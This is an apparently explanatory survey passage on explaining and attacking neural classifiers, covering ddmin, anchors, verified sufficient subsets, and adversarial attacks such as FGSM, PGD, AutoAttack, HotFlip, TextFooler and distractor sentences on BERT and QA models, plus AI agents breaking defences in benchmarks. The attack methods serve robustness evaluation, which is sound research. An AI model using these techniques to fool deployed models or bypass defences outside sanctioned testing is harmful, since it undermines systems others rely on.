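Programmers who report a crash similarly have a long input that makes a program fail and want to find the part that causes the failure. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) automated this search with a delta debugging algorithm called ddmin. Their example is an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. After 57 tests, ddmin had reduced the page to one line, and further runs reduced that line to the tag `<SELECT>`.

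If "the program crashes" becomes "the model keeps its answer", ddmin performs input reduction. It needs no confidence scores or gradients, only a yes or no after each test, which is why Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, could apply it to language-model prompts. Where input reduction deletes one word at a time, ddmin starts with large pieces:

1. Cut the input into two pieces.
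2. Test each piece alone. If one still causes the crash, keep only that piece and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, test the input with each piece left out. If the crash persists, discard the missing piece and return to step 2 with the others.
4. If nothing worked, double the number of pieces and return to step 2. Stop once the pieces are single elements.

Take an input of eight elements that crashes a program only when 1, 7 and 8 are all present. This is the run from Zeller and Hildebrandt, leaving out tests whose result is already known:

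| Input so far | Pieces | New tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12345678 | 1234, 5678 | Each half alone | No crash, so cut finer |
| 12345678 | 12, 34, 56, 78 | Each alone; without 12; without 34 | Crash without 34, so discard 34 |
| 125678 | 12, 56, 78 | Without 56 | Crash, so discard 56 |
| 1278 | 12, 78 | None | Cut finer |
| 1278 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Each alone; without 1; without 2 | Crash without 2, so discard 2 |
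| 178 | 1, 7, 8 | Without 7; without 8 | No crash, so stop |

The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single element makes the crash disappear. In the worst case, an input of n elements takes n² + 3n tests. If a single element alone causes the crash, it takes at most 2 log₂ n tests, or about 20 for a thousand elements. The last few deletions can take a large share of the tests. On one long random input that crashed the program flex, 494 tests cut the input to 2,122 characters, and removing one more character took over 10,000 more tests.

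A 1-minimal input may still contain parts that could be removed together. If a crash needs valid code, for example, a pair of brackets can survive because deleting either one alone makes the code invalid, even though the crash would remain if both were deleted. Checking every combination of deletions from a result of n elements takes up to 2ⁿ − 2 tests. Even then, the original might contain a smaller crashing input that isn't part of the result.

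Like ddmin, backward selection guarantees only that no single remaining feature can be removed, so with neural networks it can miss a smaller sufficient subset. Checking single deletions would be enough if adding features to a sufficient set never changed the model's answer, because any smaller sufficient subset would stay sufficient as features were added back, and at least one single deletion would have succeeded. But a network's confidence can rise when words are removed, as it did when the question about Tesla was reduced to "did".

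Zeller and Hildebrandt also noticed that a reduced input may crash a program for a different reason than the original input did. When they required the crash to happen at the same place in the code, the reduced inputs were larger for three of the six programs they tested. A search that checks only a model's answer has the same weakness, since the model may give the same answer to the reduced input for a different reason.

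### Anchors

Masked inputs look unlike anything in the training data, so a model's response to them may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, fill in the rest of the input at random instead. For text, they replace the other words with words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. An anchor A is a set of features that keeps the answer the same in nearly all these variations. Its precision is

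prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn at random from the variations that contain A

and Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad". A sentiment classifier that calls the review positive will almost always do the same for "This director is not bad" and other sentences of this kind.

The program estimates the precision by sampling, because there are too many variations to compute it exactly. It concentrates its samples on the candidate sets of features that are hardest to tell apart. To build these sets, it starts with no features and adds one at a time, using a beam search that keeps ten candidates. If several sets are precise enough, it picks the one that applies to the most variations, which is usually a short one.

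Anchors can expose the same failure as input reduction. A visual question answering model correctly answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", but the anchor was the single word "What", and the model also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" Unlike the remnant "did", these are whole questions, which weakens the objection that a fragment has no right answer, although the toenail question is unnatural too.

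In one study, anchors helped 26 students predict how such models behave. With no explanation, 61.5% of the predictions they chose to make about one picture were correct, and 68.4% about another. After they saw one anchor, the figures rose to 93.0% and 98.9%, although they also chose "I don't know" somewhat more often.

Anchors are less useful when the model is nearly undecided. One model gave a person a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including age range, occupation and country. Almost any change would have flipped the prediction, so the rule applied to hardly anyone else.

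### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish these methods by what happens to the features outside S.

| The rest of the input | S is sufficient if | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Masked with one fixed value | The answer stays the same | Baseline |
| Drawn at random | The answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ | Probabilistic |
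| Set to anything within a stated range | The answer always stays the same | Robust |

Sufficient input subsets belong in the top row, though for them the confidence must also reach τ, and anchors belong in the middle row. A subset that passes one test can fail another. Bassan and colleagues extracted subsets from BERT classifiers for IMDB film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, then tested how often the answer stayed the same when they replaced the other words with BERT's mask symbol or random words.

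| Task and method | Mean size | Survives masking | Survives random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, sufficient input subsets | 22.57% | 97.89% | 88.97% |
| IMDB, anchors | 1.12% | 39.60% | 89.10% |
| SNLI, sufficient input subsets | 12.74% | 49.29% | 44.84% |
| SNLI, anchors | 10% | 40.24% | 35.24% |

On film reviews, the two methods do equally well when random words replace the rest of the input, but the much shorter anchors usually fail when the rest is masked. On SNLI, both methods' subsets fail more than half the time. Reporting that a fragment is "enough" for a model therefore means little without stating what replaced the rest.

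Whether the robust definition is the strictest depends on the range of changes it allows. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues let an attack shift each pixel outside S by up to 0.12, and 98.08% of the sufficient input subsets survived. Only 46.1% survived when they turned those pixels black instead. Blacking out removes any part of the digit outside S, which a small shift leaves mostly visible. If no change within the range can flip the answer, even the empty set is sufficient. Surviving an attack also doesn't prove that a subset is sufficient, because the attack may have missed a change that would flip the answer.

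### Subsets with a proof

To prove robust sufficiency, a program has to show that no combination of values within the range changes the answer. A neural network verifier can do this for some networks. The usual method resembles input reduction. It starts with every feature fixed, frees one at a time, and leaves that feature free only if the verifier proves that the answer cannot change.

To check that a sufficient set is minimal, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own. Fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to rule out, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. This means that if no single feature can be removed, no group of features can be either. A smaller sufficient set may still exist that includes other features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in which the second and third together form a minimal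 set, while the first is sufficient alone.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is computationally intractable in general, as it is for input reduction. Bassan and colleagues prove that the robust version is in a class of problems believed to be even harder, because even checking one candidate set is difficult. Approximation doesn't help much. Under fixed masking, finding a set within a factor of n^0.99 of the smallest size, where n is the number of features, is still NP-hard. They therefore train networks to output a subset along with each answer. Explanations then take almost no extra computation, but accuracy on ImageNet fell by 4.7 points, and an attack still changed the answer for about a fifth of the subsets.

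Freeing one feature at a time is slow, and testing them separately in parallel doesn't work, because two pixels may be harmless alone but change the answer together. Boumazouza and colleagues free many at once by adding up worst cases. For each pixel, they compute an upper bound on how much it could reduce the answer's lead over a rival class. Suppose the lead is 3.0 and the bounds for four pixels are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2. The first three can vary together, since they reduce the lead by at most 2.4, but adding the fourth would bring the total to 3.6, which exceeds the lead. The program then frees those three, recomputes the bounds over a narrower set of possible changes, and looks for more pixels to free.

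On a convolutional network for MNIST, with pixels allowed to shift by 0.05, this method left an average of 122 of the 784 pixels fixed and took 5.6 seconds. VERIX+, the leading earlier method, left 160 fixed and took 57 seconds. For a traffic-sign network, the time fell from 185 seconds to 7.4. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their subsets as consistently smaller, but on one of the four networks they were larger, at 333 pixels against 313. The subsets are minimal only relative to the bounds, which overestimate how much changing pixels can affect the output, so an exact verifier can sometimes free more pixels.

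The largest network they handled is ResNet-2B, a small CIFAR-10 classifier from a verification competition, and they believe theirs are the first formal explanations for a network that complex. Batched Gradient SIS extracts subsets from a far larger network, Inception v3, but without formal proof. Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation that verification requires. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) runs the checks on simplified versions of the network, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) takes advantage of successive checks differing only in which features are fixed.

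Another option is to use a simpler kind of model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies networks that compute a separate score for each feature and add up the scores. With two classes, the worst-case effects of freeing each feature also add up, so freeing the features with the smallest effects first gives the smallest sufficient set. But such a model can't represent how "not" reverses "bad", because that effect depends on both words. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to additive models whose scores can depend on several features together.

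## Perturbing an input until the answer changes

The searches described so far look for drastic changes to an input that leave the model's answer the same. Adversarial attacks instead look for a small change that flips the answer when it shouldn't. They are simplest on images, where a program can change every pixel's value slightly.

### The problem an image attack solves

An attack starts from an image x that the model correctly classifies as y. It needs a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model does on an input. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L(x′, y) = −log f(y | x′). It is 0 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the attacker's problem in this form:

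maximise L(x′, y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ being a valid image

Here d measures distance, ε is the perturbation budget, and an image is valid if all its brightness values lie between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if the model's answer to x′ is no longer y.

Two distances are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single brightness value, and the ℓ₂ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, one for each of three colours at each pixel. The standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attack change every value by about 3% of the brightness range. An ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 lets an attack change one value by half the range, or all 3,072 by about 0.9% of the range each.

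Goodfellow and colleagues use the limited precision of digital images to justify capping the change to each pixel. An ordinary image file records 256 brightness levels and discards finer differences, so a classifier's answer should not depend on changes smaller than one level. On MNIST, researchers allow much larger changes, usually up to 0.3, because the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digit.

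### One step

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, attacks an image in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each derivative in the gradient ∇ₓL is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by ε, the most it is allowed to change, in the direction that raises the loss. For example, if ε = 0.03, values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.99 with derivatives of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3 become 0.53, 0.17 and 1.02, and the program cuts the last one back to 1. The sizes of the derivatives don't matter because ε limits each pixel separately.

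If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more than this step does. The step is exactly optimal for a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Shifting each pixel has a tiny effect, but the effects add up over hundreds of pixels. The method also works on neural networks, which are not linear. At the same budget, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

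### Many steps

The single step is weaker when the loss curves within the budget, since the gradient at x then gives the wrong direction further out. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

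Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. With an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value to its own range. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, its range is 0.47 to 0.53, so the projection moves a value of 0.54 back to 0.53. The run begins at a random point within the budget. A careful tester repeats it from several random points and counts the image as a failure if any run changes the answer.

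Mądry and colleagues applied attacks of increasing strength to an MNIST network that they had trained on attacked images to make it robust. The perturbation budget was 0.3.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% |
| 40 steps | 93.2% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, so each figure is only an upper limit on how often it withstands the worst perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 network trained the same way, accuracy was 56.1% after the single step and 45.8% after twenty steps.

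Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations than theirs. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. Croce and Hein later reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.50%, mostly with an attack that used no gradients.

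### Access and targets

An attack that computes gradients needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's internal weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may include probabilities or just the answer. With no access to the model, an attacker can still build perturbations on another network and hope that they transfer. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a seven-step attack using the network's own gradients reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Perturbations from a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those from a copy trained only on ordinary images reduced it to 86.0%. Someone checking whether a model has failures should therefore use white-box access if possible, while black-box results show what an outsider could do.

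An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen in advance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its classes are so similar that confusing them, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman, is a minor error. Targeted attacks are harder, so success with them is stronger evidence that an attack works. Evidence that a model is robust should come from untargeted attacks, since any wrong answer then counts against the model.

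Trying several target classes in turn can be a better way to find any wrong answer than running an untargeted attack. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack, restarted five times, with a version that aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted version left a lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For one model, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

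The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a thousand steps may achieve little more than fifty. A badly chosen step size can also make the whole run useless.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't have to make these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as a failure if any of them changes the model's answer.

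The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, twice the budget, to explore the allowed region. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continue from the best point found. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn and uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed for cases where cross-entropy fails.

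Cross-entropy fails when the model is extremely confident. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the three logits are 5, 3 and 1, which gives the top class a probability of 0.87. Multiplying all three by 100 doesn't change any answer the network gives, but the top probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. The loss that Croce and Hein propose is, in its untargeted form,

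DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the logit of the right class and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits 5, 3 and 1 it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after multiplying by 100.

The third attack, called FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that makes 5,000 queries and needs no gradients. This variety matters because each attack can fail badly on some model. The table gives accuracies under attack for two defended CIFAR-10 models and the one from Mądry and colleagues, all with a budget of about 0.031.

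| Model | Originally reported | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Defence A | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Defence B | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have called Defence A the most robust of the three, although suitable perturbations flip all of its correct answers. FAB found no failures on Defence B.

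Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 recently published models that gave a fixed answer to each input. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack, and it has become a standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists accuracy under AutoAttack for more than 120 defended models. In the same paper, a program chooses which attacks to combine.

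### Masked gradients

The extremely confident network is one example of a model with a masked gradient. Such a model still has adversarial perturbations, but its gradient no longer leads to them, so a gradient attack fails and the model looks robust. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause this, and a way to get around each.

A defence may include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the defence normally to get the model's answer, but compute the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but averaged over many steps it is good enough for the attack.

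Other defences alter the input at random each time, which makes any one gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long loop of computations, in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows too large to be useful. The attacker then rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the search avoids the loop.

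Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven, and to 55% for the seventh. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and one was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

Several signs should make a tester suspicious:

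- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget finds failures where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Defences A and B both show the second sign, since Square Attack did better than at least one attack with full access. The third sign can expose an impossible result without any new experiment. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. Any budget above 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. No classifier can get 70% of identical images right when their labels differ, so the attack in that paper must have been too weak.

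Some models with masked gradients don't show these five signs, however. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observing that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues also note that although one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker should have tried something else.

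### AI agents as attackers

Working out why an attack fails and adapting it takes expert time, and researchers have begun to give this work to AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 51 image defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent broke a defence if it reduced the model's accuracy to below half its normal value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 of those, but it broke 11 of the 51 real ones, the best result on that set.

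The agents built each attack in stages, which shows where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. It made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Masked gradients were the other obstacle. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixels, which didn't help it find a perturbation. The agent never found the fix when a gradient existed but didn't lead to a successful attack.

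Those results are from March 2025, and agents have since moved from applying known attacks to designing new ones. In *Claudini* (2026), the algorithms that agents devised for attacking language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods but rarely contained new ideas.

### Swapping characters and words

In text, the gradient can still suggest which swap to make. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a list with a 1 in that character's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Swapping character a for character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore the difference between two derivatives:

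score(a → b) = ∂L/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂L/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

For a model that looks up an embedding for each token, this equals (e_b − e_a) · ∂L/∂e. Input reduction scores a deletion with the same kind of estimate, but it moves the embedding to zero instead of to another token's embedding. If e_a = (2, −1), e_b = (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.3), the difference is (−1, 2) and the swap should raise the loss by −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5.

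HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible character swap with one forward and one backward pass. A 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 single swaps, and testing them exactly would take a separate run of the model for each. To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses beam search and recomputes the gradient after each swap.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that sorts news articles into four topics by reading them character by character. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters, and only changes that didn't produce another real word. In an article about the Soweto township marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism", changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's answer from world news with 57% confidence to science and technology with 95%. Using a beam search of width ten, the attack made the network wrong with at least 90% confidence on more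 than nine articles in ten. The changes lowered people's median accuracy only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Swapping whole words worked far less often. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace stopwords. With one or two swaps, they could change the sentiment classifier's label on only 41 reviews, about 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one of these, a negative review that called "Enigma" a good name for a film, the attack changed "good" to "terrific".

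### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported a much higher success rate with TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs only the model's answers and probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, measure its importance score, and rank the words from most to least important. Leave out stopwords.
2. For the next word on the list, collect up to 50 words with similar embeddings and keep those with the same part of speech.
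3. Try each candidate in the sentence. A separate model turns the old and new sentences into vectors, and the program drops the candidate if the vectors are not similar enough.
4. If any remaining candidate flips the answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise use the one that lowers the confidence most, and return to step 2.

TextFooler uses the same importance score as input reduction, but it starts with the most important words instead of the least important. Much of the attack's effect comes from this ranking. On a set of short film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but when it changed the same share of words at random positions, accuracy was still 68.3%. On the longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% after the attack changed 6.1% of the words on average, using about 1,100 queries per review. On SNLI, accuracy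 fell from 89.4% to 4.0%.

Jin and colleagues also asked people to label 100 altered texts from each of two tasks. People gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. Even if these figures are right, some of the model's "errors" may have been reasonable answers to the altered text. In one example they discuss, the premise says that a kid is running, and replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis changes the correct label from entailment to neutral.

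### When a synonym changes the meaning

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) checked the altered texts more strictly. Jin and colleagues had asked people whether two sentences were similar, and a reader may well say yes because the sentences share most of their words. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and had proposed 4 ("agree") as the minimum. TextFooler's changes scored 3.28 on average, and those of GeneticAttack, an earlier attack that evolves its word swaps, scored 2.70.

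One of TextFooler's successes changed the meaning of a film review. The original said that the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The altered version had them deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's answer changed from positive to negative, which is reasonable because "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms.

Morris and colleagues then attacked BERT classifiers using TextFooler's search with tighter limits. They raised the required similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, values they had chosen by asking people, and added a grammar checker.

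| Dataset | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, stricter limits | Meaning score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41, 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05, 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37, 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not measured |
| MultiNLI (mixed sources) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not measured |

Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity. Without it, the success rate on Yelp went back up to 74.6%. The strict limits probably also exclude some swaps that people would accept, so the true rate of valid attacks may be higher than the third column shows. The attack also tries only synonyms, and Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would classify careful paraphrases of whole sentences. Still, the attacks that succeed under the strict limits expose real errors. For example, "Skip the film and buy the philip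 glass soundtrack cd" is plainly negative, but changing "film" to "films" made BERT classify it as positive.

Loose limits can also make one search look better than another. Jin and colleagues had reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, GeneticAttack had slightly higher success rates, 95.0% compared with 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% compared with 10.6% under the strict ones. Under the strict limits, however, GeneticAttack needed about 4,400 queries per text, while TextFooler needed 27.

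A text attack's success rate therefore means little unless people check the altered sentences. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports both the usual success rate and an estimated "real" one, which counts an altered sentence only if human annotators judge that it kept its meaning.

### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang add misleading sentences to SQuAD paragraphs, which avoids the need for faithful paraphrases. An added sentence can mean anything as long as it doesn't contradict the right answer. Their main attack, AddSent, builds the sentence from the question in four steps. Their example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

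1. Change the meaning of the question. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
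4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar, and have others reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that gives the worst result, so it needs only a few black-box queries.

Jia and Liang measured F1, which gives partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the correct one. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and no model was robust. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of this drop comes from counting only the worst result over several versions, which gives people more chances to make a mistake. When one approved sentence was chosen at random instead, people scored 89.2. This method needs no access to the model, but it still reduced all sixteen models to 56.0 or less.

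A second attack, AddAny, adds words that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random words and replaces them one at a time with whichever common word or word from the question lowers the model's score most. Average F1 on four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. AddAny needs the model's probabilities and many more queries than AddSent, and its word strings transfer much less well to other models than AddSent's sentences do. A string made for one model lowered that model's F1 to 2.7 but left another at 48.8.

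Jia and Liang attribute the failures to overstability, meaning that the models rely on the words the distractor shares with the question and fail to detect the changes in meaning made in step 1. The errors fit this explanation. When a distractor made one of the four main models fail, the model took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. When people answered wrongly, they took their answer from that sentence only 27.3% of the time.

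The models also withstood the attack better on short questions, as they should if they rely on words shared by the question and the distractor. AddSent always changes at least one word, so a distractor built from a short question may share almost nothing with it, while one built from a long question still repeats most of it. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those that one model still answered correctly under attack, but only 11.8% of those it then got wrong.

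## Changing the meaning while the answer stays the same

Jia and Liang built their distractors by changing the meaning of a question and putting the result into the paragraph. Welbl and colleagues instead gave the altered question to the model, to see whether it would still return the old answer. One objection to input reduction is that nobody knows what a model should do with a fragment. This method avoids that objection because an altered question is still a whole question. If the question is about something that isn't in the paragraph, the model should decline to answer.

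Welbl and colleagues worked mainly with SQuAD2.0 because models trained on it can return "NoAnswer". It extends SQuAD with over 43,000 questions that the accompanying paragraphs don't answer.

### Swapping names and words

In one SQuAD2.0 paragraph, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. A BERT model was asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" and answered "San Mateo" with confidence 0.98. When Welbl and colleagues replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model gave the same answer with confidence 0.99.

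This is an entity swap, which replaces a name with another name of the same type. The software that labels names presumably labeled "Fort Caroline" as a person, so a physicist's name replaced it. A part-of-speech swap replaces a word with another of the same grammatical class, so that "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" The replacements come from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the training set, which supplied an average of 5,126 names per type and 2,337 words per class. Part-of-speech swaps skip prepositions, determiners and some other classes because swapping these words often changes little or spoils the sentence.

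Let ŷ be the model's answer to the original input x, and let x′ be the same paragraph with an altered question. The attack succeeds if

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x)

This criterion is stricter than requiring the same answer. If the model's confidence in "San Mateo" had fallen from 0.98 to 0.95, the attack would not have counted as a success, even though the model would still have answered "San Mateo" when asked what Oppenheimer was renamed to.

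The search needs only the model's probabilities, and it works like this:

1. Try up to η randomly chosen swaps on the question.
2. If one of them raises the probability of ŷ above its original value, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep the b altered questions with the highest probability of ŷ, and try up to η further swaps on each.
4. Repeat until the questions contain ρ swaps.

The search runs the model at most b · ρ · η times per question. Welbl and colleagues set b to 5, so their largest search, with ρ = 6 and η = 256, runs it at most 7,680 times.

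They also searched existing questions for x′, which would guarantee natural wording. This rarely worked. In one case where it did, the model answered "What religion were the Normans?" with "Catholic orthodoxy" at confidence 0.78. It gave the same answer at confidence 0.84 to "IP and AM are most commonly defined by what type of proof system?"

### Success rates and validity

Welbl and colleagues attacked BERT on held-out SQuAD2.0 questions, excluding those it had answered with "NoAnswer". With one swap and η = 32, part-of-speech swaps succeeded on more than 60% of questions and entity swaps on 34%. Larger budgets raised these figures to 95% and 54.7%. On the original SQuAD, a single entity swap succeeded on 70% of questions, though this figure is harder to interpret because the model could not decline to answer.

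A swap can also leave the right answer unchanged or turn the question into nonsense, so Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind, from searches with ρ = 6 and η = 256.

| Altered question | Entity swaps | Part-of-speech swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: needs a different answer or has none | 84% | 51% |
| Has the same right answer as before | 5% | 15% |
| Makes no sense | 5% | 24% |
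| Has a syntax error | 6% | 10% |

Multiplying the highest success rates by these shares gives about 46% for entity swaps and 48% for part-of-speech swaps, so most of the apparent advantage of part-of-speech swaps comes from bad questions. Both figures are probably too low, because the search stops at its first success. If that attack is invalid, the same question may still have a valid one that the search never reached.

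Welbl and colleagues use "valid" loosely, however. The word fits "When did Tuvalu withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?", which originally asked about the United States, but they also counted "What percentage of Victorians are Girlish?" and "What does the EU's digimon rest on?" as valid. The paragraph doesn't answer these questions, but a reader might find them as puzzling as a fragment. The complaint about unnatural inputs applies much less to entity swaps like the Tuvalu question, and Welbl and colleagues used only those in the rest of their work, including their defences.

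### Which questions are vulnerable

Before the attack, the model's average confidence was 72.9% on the questions that the entity attack could break and 83.8% on the others. Part of this difference follows from the success condition, since confidence that starts at 99% has little room to rise. But the model was also less accurate on the vulnerable questions, with 56.4% of its answers exactly right, compared with 73.0% over the whole evaluation set.

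Vulnerable questions were slightly longer, averaging 12.3 tokens against 11.1. Questions starting with "What" were more resistant, making up 56.4% of the questions that survived but only 42.1% of the vulnerable ones. Welbl and colleagues suggest that this is because "What" reveals little about the type of answer. A model can often answer a "Where" question by picking out a place and ignoring the rest of the question, so a search can change the rest without changing the answer. Questions that name countries, cities and other political places were particularly vulnerable, possibly because the embeddings of these names lie close together.

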